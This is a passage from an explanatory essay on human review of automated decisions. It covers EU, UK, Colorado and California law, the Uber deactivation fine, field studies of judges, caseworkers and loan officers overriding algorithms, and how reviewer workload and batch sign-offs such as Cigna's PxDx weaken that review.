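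The Act's list of high-risk uses includes creditworthiness assessments, recruitment and decisions about public benefits. The duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

Article 14 would help with the nursing-care case, because the provider would have to make the model's limitations clear to the doctor. It does less for a person who wants to contest a decision, because it doesn't entitle anyone to a review. A lender could buy a system with an excellent override function, train its staff to use it, and still have no procedure for considering an applicant's objection. The applicant would have to find a right to review elsewhere, such as in Article 22 or the consumer credit directive.

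### The Uber fine

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far is for decisions in which, according to the regulator, no human took part. On 21 August 2026 the AP announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated a driver's account if it detected possible fraud or if the driver's customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

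Reuters journalist Toby Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software's grounds for suspecting fraud included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that drivers had accepted without meaning to complete. A detour, for example, needs a human assessment because the software can detect that a car left the shortest route, but a person could ask the driver why and learn that the police had closed the road. According to the AP, nobody did this before the software acted. The French data protection authority worked with the AP on the case, and CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions.

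The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took the lead because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. It had already fined the company €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

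Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. Sterling reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud are usually brief, and that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and other grounds, including suspected fraud.

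The disagreement over permanent deactivations is factual, and the courts will have to resolve it. Uber has appealed, and there was no final judgment when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. The courts may reduce or annul it. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the total value of announced GDPR fines.

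The fraud suspensions raise a harder question about timing. If the software suspends a driver on Friday evening and an employee reinstates them on Monday, the driver loses a weekend's earnings, which the review doesn't restore. A platform has good reason to act quickly against fraud, and it could argue that a human review the next morning is soon enough. But the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in the authority's statement, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Mills & Reeve draws a milder lesson, that a human should remain available to step in when people think the automation has treated them unfairly. That would be unsafe advice for a company in Uber's position, because an appeal is a safeguard for automated decisions that already fall under an exception in Article 22, and offering an appeal doesn't create one.

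### Involvement and intervention in the UK

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, but the Act doesn't list what a person has to do for the involvement to be meaningful.

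British deployers have more freedom to automate than European ones. Mills & Reeve explains that they can now rely on their "legitimate interests" for many automated decisions, instead of showing a contract, a legal obligation or consent. In return, they must tell people about the decisions and give them a way to contest them, including a human review. The firm adds that Uber's process wouldn't necessarily have been lawful in Britain.

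The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, distinguishes between *human involvement* and *human intervention*. Involvement comes before the decision and determines whether it counts as solely automated. Intervention comes after the decision, at the affected person's request. The terms are worth using elsewhere because they prevent a deployer from offering one as proof of the other. Our underwriter's sign-off is involvement, however thorough it is, while the appeals desk provides intervention.

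Separate names don't remove the incentive that the word "solely" creates. The British safeguards also apply only to solely automated decisions, so a lender whose underwriters are meaningfully involved doesn't have to offer human intervention under these rules.

### Colorado's definition

Deployers in Colorado have less to gain from a human who only nominally makes the decision. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision in areas such as lending, employment, housing and insurance, so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. A person who gets an adverse outcome can ask how to correct inaccurate data and can request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", to the extent commercially reasonable. A Colorado resident in our applicant's position would therefore have a right that the federal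 notice rule doesn't provide.

The Act also defines meaningful human review in unusual detail. The deployer must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review, must consider the "relevant, available primary evidence", and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. The deployer doesn't have to reveal source code or other trade secrets.

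The card statement counts as "available" once the applicant has sent it in, so a reviewer who ignores it has not carried out a meaningful review. It is less clear whether the reviewer would have to ask for a statement the applicant never thought to send. A duty to request obvious missing documents would make the review much more useful to people who don't know what to submit.

These requirements apply only if the system's output materially influenced the decision, and lenders and employers have fought hardest over that threshold. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law invited comments on two versions. Under the stricter one, an output counts unless its effect on the outcome was trivial, while under the looser one it counts only if it was a substantial factor. Both versions presume that an output influenced the decision if the outcome matched it and the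 decision-maker either saw the output or saw information it had screened.

A deployer could rebut the presumption in several ways. The most useful, which appears in the stricter version, is to show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. A manager choosing whom to promote, for example, would interview the candidates and write down a choice before opening the software's ranking. A regulator can then check the condition that is otherwise the hardest of the six to observe, but the manager can't use the ranking to guide the interviews.

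AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, objected to the stricter version because it would make nearly every model output material, even where other factors drove the decision. It preferred the looser version but disliked its focus on a human's independent analysis. It argued that high-volume lenders often decide by documented policy rules, with a model's score as only one input. The argument has some merit when a rule has nothing to do with the model, such as a refusal to lend to anyone who is currently bankrupt. But software can apply that rule without anyone considering the applicant's case, and an applicant whose file wrongly records a bankruptcy needs a human review as badly as ours does.

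The department kept the presumption in its interim draft of October 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives an example from the draft in which a tool scores employees for promotion. The draft presumes that the score influenced the decision even if the manager also interviews every candidate and reads their files. Such a broad threshold is workable because the consequences of crossing it are fairly mild. A company that falls under the Colorado Act mainly has to give notices, correct data and offer a second look, whereas under Article 22 a deployer in that position may be unable to use the system at all.

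The law firm Ogletree (2026) reports that the department's August proposal stressed the independence of the review and the reviewer's authority to override an adverse outcome. The proposed rules would also have barred automated help in the review. Such a bar makes sense because a reviewer who uses a second model to check the first may simply defer to the second instead, especially if both models use the same wrong card limit. But an absolute bar would be a problem for our applicant, because the reviewer has to rerun the scoring model to find out whether the correct limit adds the missing 12 points. A sensible rule would let software recalculate the score and leave the judgment on the appeal to the reviewer.

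Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) also describes uncertainty at the October hearing on the draft over whether a review should be judged by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. In a single appeal, the review has to be judged by its quality, because some refusals are correct and a reviewer who confirms one after reading everything has done the job properly. Outcomes are informative only when they are compared across many cases.

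### Final rules and a court order

The department adopted its final rules on 19 November 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Enforcement may start later because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the Act in federal court. Under an order in that case, xAI has until 17 December, 28 days after the rules were adopted, to ask the court to block the Act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that Colorado's attorney general can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court has ruled on that request. The firm notes that xAI might not file. Deployers will have legal duties from January either way, but for a time nobody may be able to penalise them for ignoring an appeal.

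### California's narrower threshold

California's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but their threshold resembles the European one. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret and use its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A company covered by the rules must generally let people opt out of the automated decision, unless it offers an appeal to a human who meets similar requirements.

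A California employer that uses the promotion tool is outside the rules if its manager understands the scores, reads the files and can ignore the ranking. A rejected employee then gets no appeal under those rules, but in Colorado the same employee could probably request one.

California's rules also reach fewer organisations. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that many systems will fall outside them because the state's underlying privacy law is limited in scope. That law also exempts much of the personal information that lenders collect under federal financial privacy rules, so it may do little for our loan applicant.

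The table compares the written requirements of the three most detailed tests. It leaves out the GDPR and the UK Act, which don't define a genuine review.

| Condition | EU AI Act | Colorado Act | California regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | Can approve, modify or override the decision | Can change the decision |
| Evidence | No express requirement | Relevant, available primary evidence | The output and other relevant information |
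| Understanding | The system's capacities and limitations | Intended use, limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors | How to interpret and use the output |
| Independence from the first decision | No express requirement | Not in the Act, but in the proposed rules | No express requirement |
| Time | Only "necessary support" | No express requirement | No express requirement |
| No default to the output | Awareness of automation bias | Express requirement | Must analyse the output |

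The most serious omission is a requirement that reviewers have enough time. A deployer could give its reviewers authority, training and access to every document, and then assign each one 120 appeals a day. A regulator could argue that someone with four minutes for a 60-page medical record did not "consider" the evidence, but it would first have to discover the workload and then win the argument. A rule about staffing would have made the duty clear from the start.

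### Cost, timing and small firms

Each of the six conditions costs money, and businesses have objected to Colorado's rules on those grounds. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the department never published a quantitative estimate of compliance costs. He also asks for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, staged deadlines that start with human review. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", a policy that Crenshaw says is undefined and doesn't bind anyone later.

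The complaint about timing is reasonable. The department adopted the rules six weeks before the Act takes effect, and a company without an appeals desk can't easily hire and train reviewers in that time. But companies have known the Act's own definition of a meaningful review since May, so they could have begun with the parts that didn't depend on the rules.

Small firms have a particular grievance with Colorado's new AI Act. It has no exemption for small businesses and carries fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). The earlier AI law, which was replaced before taking effect, had such an exemption.

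Suppose that one in 20 refused applicants asks for a review and each review takes half an hour. A lender that refuses 1,000 people a year then needs 25 hours of reviewing, and one that refuses 400,000 needs 10,000 hours, or about six full-time employees. The reviewing cost per refusal is the same for both, but the fixed costs of writing procedures, training someone and keeping records weigh more heavily on the small lender. A firm with three employees may also have nobody who wasn't involved in the first decision. Under the interim draft, it could use a reviewer from outside the company.

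The legislature answered the cost objection by requiring human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The final rules list factors for deciding what is reasonable, including the potential harm to the consumer, the review's cost and technical feasibility, and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review on this ground must support its decision with specific evidence, as National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports.

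This is a fair compromise if companies assess the cost case by case. Checking one card statement takes a few minutes, and a wrongly refused loan can do real harm, so it's hard to see how a lender could reasonably decline our applicant's request. A dispute over a medical prediction might need a specialist for several hours, but the potential harm is usually greater. The phrase becomes dangerous if a company is allowed to cite the total cost of its appeals, because the company that automates the most refusals would then have the best excuse for reviewing none of them. The burden of proof should discourage this, but only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so an applicant who thinks a lender's excuse is unreasonable can report it to that office but can't sue under the Act.

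## Whether human overrides improve decisions

A reviewer can have authority, evidence, time and independence and still predict repayment less accurately than the software. The fourth premise of the usual argument is that reviewers' changes improve on the system's decisions. Some field studies support this and others contradict it, partly because people use "override" to mean several different things.

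Our lender's appeals reviewer may fix a data error by changing the card limit from $2,000 to $6,000 and rerunning the application, which leaves the prediction to the model. The reviewer could also grant an exception under a written policy, such as one that lets existing customers borrow if they score no more than 15 points below the cutoff. Sometimes the reviewer has information that the model lacks, such as that the applicant has signed a contract for a better-paid job. Or the reviewer may have only the data the model used and disagree with its prediction because a missed payment eleven months ago doesn't seem very serious.

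A card statement shows whether the data were wrong, and anyone can check an exception against the policy. A job contract is harder to assess because the reviewer has to judge how much it improves the chance of repayment. Overrides based only on disagreement with the model are the least likely to improve decisions, because a model fitted to thousands of repayment histories is usually based on better evidence than one employee has about what a missed payment predicts. Most field studies combine all these kinds of override, so their averages may not apply to a review that mainly corrects records.

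### Approvals below the cut-off and refusals above it

Lenders also classify overrides by direction. In a *low-side* override, the lender gives an applicant a better outcome than the algorithm's result, usually by approving someone below the cut-off. In a *high-side* override, the lender gives a worse one, as Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* explains. Our applicant, with 188 points, wants a low-side override. The software would have approved an applicant with 210 points, so an underwriter who rejects that applicant over doubts about job security is making a high-side override.

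Overrides in either direction can hide discrimination. Suppose that underwriters approve 30 of every 100 white applicants who score between 185 and 199, but 15 of every 100 Black applicants in the same range. The model scores both groups the same way, and the gap comes entirely from the staff's decisions. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that inconsistent overrides on either side may amount to disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. An examination document from the FFIEC, the council of US banking regulators, requests the number of high-side and low-side overrides of each type and any guidance given to staff.

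In 2025, two of those regulators stopped examining banks for disparate impact, which means neutral policies that produce unequal results. Alix's *AI Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance* reports that they still examine banks for disparate treatment. Override records therefore remain useful evidence.

### Why an override rate says little

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong. A reviewer correctly overrides 60% of the wrong decisions, or 12, but also wrongly overrides 3% of the 980 correct ones, or about 29. After the review, 8 of the original errors remain and there are about 29 new ones, so about 37 decisions are wrong instead of 20.

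This reviewer isn't obviously incompetent, since they catch most errors and leave 97% of correct decisions alone. But there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even a low rate of false alarms outweighs the catches. In general, let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

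c × e > f × (1 − e)

which is the same as e > f / (c + f). For this reviewer, the system must be wrong more than 4.8% of the time before the review helps. The table varies the system and the reviewer, with 1,000 decisions in each row.

| Wrong before review | Errors caught | Correct decisions wrongly changed | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Wrong after review | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
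| 20 | 60% | 3% | 12 | 29 | 37 | 4.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 3% | 20 | 29 | 29 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 60% | 1% | 12 | 10 | 18 | 2.2% |
| 60 | 60% | 0.6% | 36 | 6 | 30 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 60% | 3% | 60 | 27 | 67 | 8.7% |

The reviewers in the first and fourth rows both override about 4% of decisions, yet one nearly doubles the number of errors and the other halves it, so the override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer reduces errors. The second and third rows show that, with an accurate system, leaving correct decisions alone matters more than catching every error.

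The same reviewer will usually do better on appeals than on routine sign-off. If people with good cases are more likely to appeal, a higher share of the appealed decisions will be wrong. With 200 wrong decisions among 1,000 appeals, the reviewer from the first row would make 120 good overrides and 24 bad ones, even if the applicants supplied no new evidence.

These counts give all errors equal weight. If the 1,000 decisions in the first row are all refusals, the 12 good overrides give loans to people who will repay and the 29 bad ones give loans to people who will default. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is at least two and a half times as bad as a defaulted loan still has reason to keep this reviewer, but the lender will probably disagree because it loses money on the defaults.

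The share of errors a reviewer catches may also depend on how good the system is. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, so a better algorithm can produce worse joint decisions than a weaker one.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. A glitch fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros, so some of the scores it displayed were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports.

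Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigators who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the others. The workers had evidently noticed something that the displayed score did not reflect.

They had several advantages over our underwriter. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family in the county's records, which still held the correct data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Our underwriter has only a credit report with the same wrong limit the software used.

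The workers were less successful when the score was too high, the error that hurts our applicant. Only in the highest band were they clearly less likely to investigate overestimated cases. The tool flagged some of the riskiest cases, which workers had to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases, and still investigated 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. The study also mostly measures whether people could undo a glitch, which is easier than predicting better than a model that works properly.

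### Managers and judges who overruled good advice

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An earlier version of the paper, covering 131 locations, reports that workers stayed about 15% longer once the firms used the test. Managers could still make exceptions to its recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers. They should have ended up with better ones if managers made exceptions because they knew something useful about the applicants.

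In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. When deciding whether to release defendants before trial, the judges could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. They overrode 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

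It is difficult to tell whether such overrides were right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Angelova and her co-authors dealt with it as follows:

1. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The fair comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Fixing the number released separates a judge's skill from leniency.
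2. The judge detained some of those 80, so their behaviour is missing from the data.
3. The court assigned cases almost at random, so other judges saw similar defendants and released more of them. The researchers used the misconduct rates under these judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given score had gone free.

Compared with the algorithm, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so in this court too, the override rate was not a measure of skill.

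A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict this. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge either released the defendant on a signature or demanded cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and about 25% when the judge had. Seeing it didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. But the tool alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

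The two studies count errors differently. The Dane County tool was harsher than the judge, and the trial counted cash bail as an error if the defendant would have behaved well without it. Since most defendants behave well, a lenient judge makes fewer errors of this kind even without any insight into individuals. Angelova and her co-authors removed this advantage by holding the release rate constant, so their result is better evidence about skill at ranking defendants. The trial suggests that human discretion can be useful when a tool's threshold is badly set. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a language model on its own did worse than the judge, but that result is from 2024 and may not hold for current models.

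### Loan officers

Recent lending studies are more favourable to human reviewers. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend and on what terms. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

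Across 18,490 loans, the officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the model's terms. The officers did better on 57% of loans. But they also lent more, 162,000 yuan on average against the 127,000 that the model recommended, which weakens this evidence. As a share of the amount lent, their average gain was only 0.2%. The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the model's terms. The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show how many good applicants the officers refused.

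In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. They varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those made by the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains how evaluators working with an algorithm reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. The algorithm was already very accurate, and the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Evaluators did best when they overrode it because its stated factors seemed to contradict one another. Disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's rationale hardly changed how often evaluators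 disagreed with it, but it helped them choose the right cases to override.

Reasons may therefore be more useful to a reviewer than to the applicant who gets them in a letter, but they aren't always enough. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found in another field experiment, at an Asian microloan company, that evaluators improved significantly when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. The Allegheny workers saw no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought an explanation might have exposed the glitch, or might have discouraged the workers from checking the original records.

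### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias makes reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and co-authors in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly without a wrong suggestion, but only 19.8% with one. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

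*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and co-authors in which physicians consulted a language model either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than physicians with conventional resources, but physicians working with the model were not clearly better than the model alone. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that the doctors improved the model's decisions. In an earlier study that *AI Consilium* also cites, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

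People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked cadets at the US military academy and members of the public to identify aircraft with suggestions from an AI. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, likewise finds that judges often override the tools and show no sign of relying on them too much. In one study in the review, a tool's recommendations influenced judges less over time.

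De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest that the difference reflects the kind of task studied. Most evidence of automation bias comes from tasks with an answer that a person could check, such as reading a scan or flying a plane, while most evidence of people rejecting algorithms comes from forecasts of human behaviour. A loan decision involves both kinds of task. An underwriter might accept the wrong card limit without checking it, then override a sound estimate of whether someone will repay. Accountability and the design of the screen also matter, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so reviewers at one organisation may not behave like those at another.

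### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

The skilled bail judges made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the unskilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The unskilled judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

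Extra information can also come with a conflict of interest. At the Chinese lender, officers added more value when their notes recorded that a borrower's family would support repayment. They added less value, by about 1% of the loan amount, when the borrower came from their own home town. An officer may well know more about people from home, but may also want to do them a favour.

In July 2024 the company began judging officers on defaults as well as the number of loans they approved. Chen and colleagues report that the loss from hometown favouritism then fell from 1.6% to 0.3% of the loan amount, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But the pressure to approve loans remained, and officers who lagged behind their colleagues in approvals did even worse than before.

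Judges' incentives may also affect whether they override a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone against the tool's advice may take all the blame if it goes wrong.

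Overrides are a particularly weak safeguard when the organisation wants the harsher outcome. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a US immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers then became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, and supervisors reversed more of the officers' decisions to release.

Reviewers also need to find out whether their decisions were right. *Man and machine* notes that people predicted reoffending considerably better in an experiment that gave them immediate feedback than in studies that didn't. Lenders get such feedback on low-side overrides, which approve applicants who scored below the cutoff, because they can see whether the loans are repaid. They get none on high-side overrides, which refuse applicants who scored above it, so an underwriter can keep refusing good customers without learning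 that these decisions were mistakes.

Even the feedback on low-side overrides is easy to misread. Suppose a lender will accept anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Ordinary approvals repay 96% of the time and low-side overrides 92%. On average the overrides met the lender's standard, even though they look like failures next to the ordinary approvals. To find out whether its underwriters' refusals were any good, the lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and record who repays, but it would lose some money on these loans.

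### Overrides that favour some groups

Overrides can create unequal treatment even when the software gives two people the same score. Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because decision-makers differed in how closely they followed the tool. According to De-Arteaga and her co-authors, Albright identified two causes in an earlier version of this work, on bail in Kentucky. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

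The difference between counties can produce a racial gap in release rates even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose a judge in one county follows 90% of recommendations to release, and a judge in another follows 60%. Each has 100 such cases. In the first county, 80 of the defendants are white and 20 are Black, and in the second the numbers are reversed. Overall, 84% of the white defendants and 66% of the Black defendants go free. A bank with strict and lenient branches could have the same problem, and checking each underwriter separately wouldn't reveal it.

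*Man and machine* reports that when judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool, they tended to give Black people longer sentences. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) raises a similar concern about lenders that send a model's uncertain predictions to a human. If the model leans towards approval and the human refuses the loan, the applicant would have been better off without human review. If such refusals fall more often on a protected group, human review would increase the discrimination it was meant to prevent.

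Human overrides don't always make decisions less fair. In Allegheny County, workers were about equally willing to follow the tool for Black and white children. Lu and Zhang found that extensive information combined with explanations reduced gender bias. The best bail judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

### Whether the law should rely on overrides

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green concludes that most research shows people can't provide the protection these policies assume, so the policies give agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms and shift the blame to front-line staff. Before an agency uses an algorithm,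 Green would require it to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and to get public approval.

Human review may also give the public false confidence in a decision. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found that customers of a European savings bank were more likely to follow investment advice when a human banker had the final say over the AI's advice. The banker's role did not reduce the quality of the advice, and customers benefited from following it. But a refused applicant might be just as ready to accept a wrong decision because a person had confirmed it.

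Green's general conclusion now looks too pessimistic, given the later lending experiments. The demand for evidence is still sound, because results vary too much for a lender to assume that its own underwriters resemble the successful evaluators rather than the typical bail judge. Evidence that people override algorithms badly in routine decisions doesn't establish that review after a complaint will fail, as Green expects it to. Our applicant's card statement gives the reviewer a fact that the software didn't have, and the reviewer can check it without being good at forecasting who will repay.

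## How workload and fatigue affect reviewers

The fifth premise of the usual argument is that reviewers still make good decisions with a full queue and limited time. But our lender's underwriter might catch most bad refusals on a quiet morning and almost none during a rush. People tend to use the word "fatigue" for four different problems that can cause such failures. A reviewer may have too little time for each case, lose concentration over a long session, or stop taking alarms seriously after seeing hundreds of false ones. Reviewers also miss errors more often when errors are rare, even if they are rested and in no hurry.

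The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A lunch break does nothing for an analyst who has 72 seconds to do a 12-minute check.

### Too many cases for the time available

Suppose a bank's automated compliance system raises 400 alerts a day about customers' transactions, and one analyst works a 480-minute day. That leaves 1.2 minutes per alert. A real check, in which the analyst reads the account history, looks into the customer's business and writes down a conclusion, takes 12 minutes. The analyst can therefore check 40 alerts properly, or a tenth of them. With R reviewers who each work M minutes a day, and A alerts that need c minutes each, the share they can check is

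(R × M) / (A × c)

up to a maximum of 100%. The formula ignores meetings, which lower the share, and alerts that anyone could settle in a minute, which raise it.

The bank can change the number of alerts, the number of analysts or the depth of each check, or it can check only a sample. To compare these options, suppose 20 of the 400 alerts are genuine, and 12 of those 20 are among the 40 alerts with the highest risk scores. Suppose also that analysts recognise every genuine case when they do a full check, but only a quarter of them when they glance at each alert for 1.2 minutes.

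| What the bank does | Full checks per day | Genuine cases found | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has one analyst glance at everything | 0 | 5 | Misses 15 cases, though a person has "reviewed" all 400 alerts |
| Raises the threshold so that only the top 40 trigger an alert | 40 | 12 | Nobody looks at the other 8 |
| Hires nine more analysts | 400 | 20 | Nine more salaries |
| Checks 40 alerts at random | 40 | 2 on average | Misses 18 cases |

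The analyst could also spend half a minute on each alert to sort them, then use the remaining 280 minutes for 23 full checks. This works better than raising the threshold only if the analyst's half-minute look sorts the alerts considerably better than the software's score does.

Random sampling finds the fewest cases, but it is the only way to learn what the unchecked alerts contain without much extra work. After 20 working days, the bank would have checked 800 alerts and found about 40 genuine cases, enough to estimate how many it misses at each possible threshold. It would be sensible for the bank to reserve a few of its 40 daily checks for random sampling.

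When reviewers run short of time, who is harmed depends on what the bank does with the alerts that nobody checks. If it closes them, some money launderers escape. If it keeps the payments blocked until someone clears them, it mostly harms innocent customers, who account for 380 of the 400 alerts in this example.

### Denials signed in batches

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system the American health insurer Cigna used to review claims. For certain tests and treatments, Cigna had a list of the diagnoses that justified each one. When a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial and one of the company's doctors signed off, often on a whole batch at once. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way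 over two months in 2022, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours, the work of about 30 doctors employed full time for the two months. The totals for individual doctors also indicate very short reviews, and they don't depend on the 1.2-second average. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which allows less than ten seconds per claim even if the doctor did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days.

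A patient in the report, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found that the test was justified.

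Cigna called the coverage a gross mischaracterisation. It says PxDx is simple sorting technology that matches codes, applies to about 50 low-cost procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. The review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care, and a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says most patients pay nothing extra, because providers in its network shouldn't bill them for a claim denied this way.

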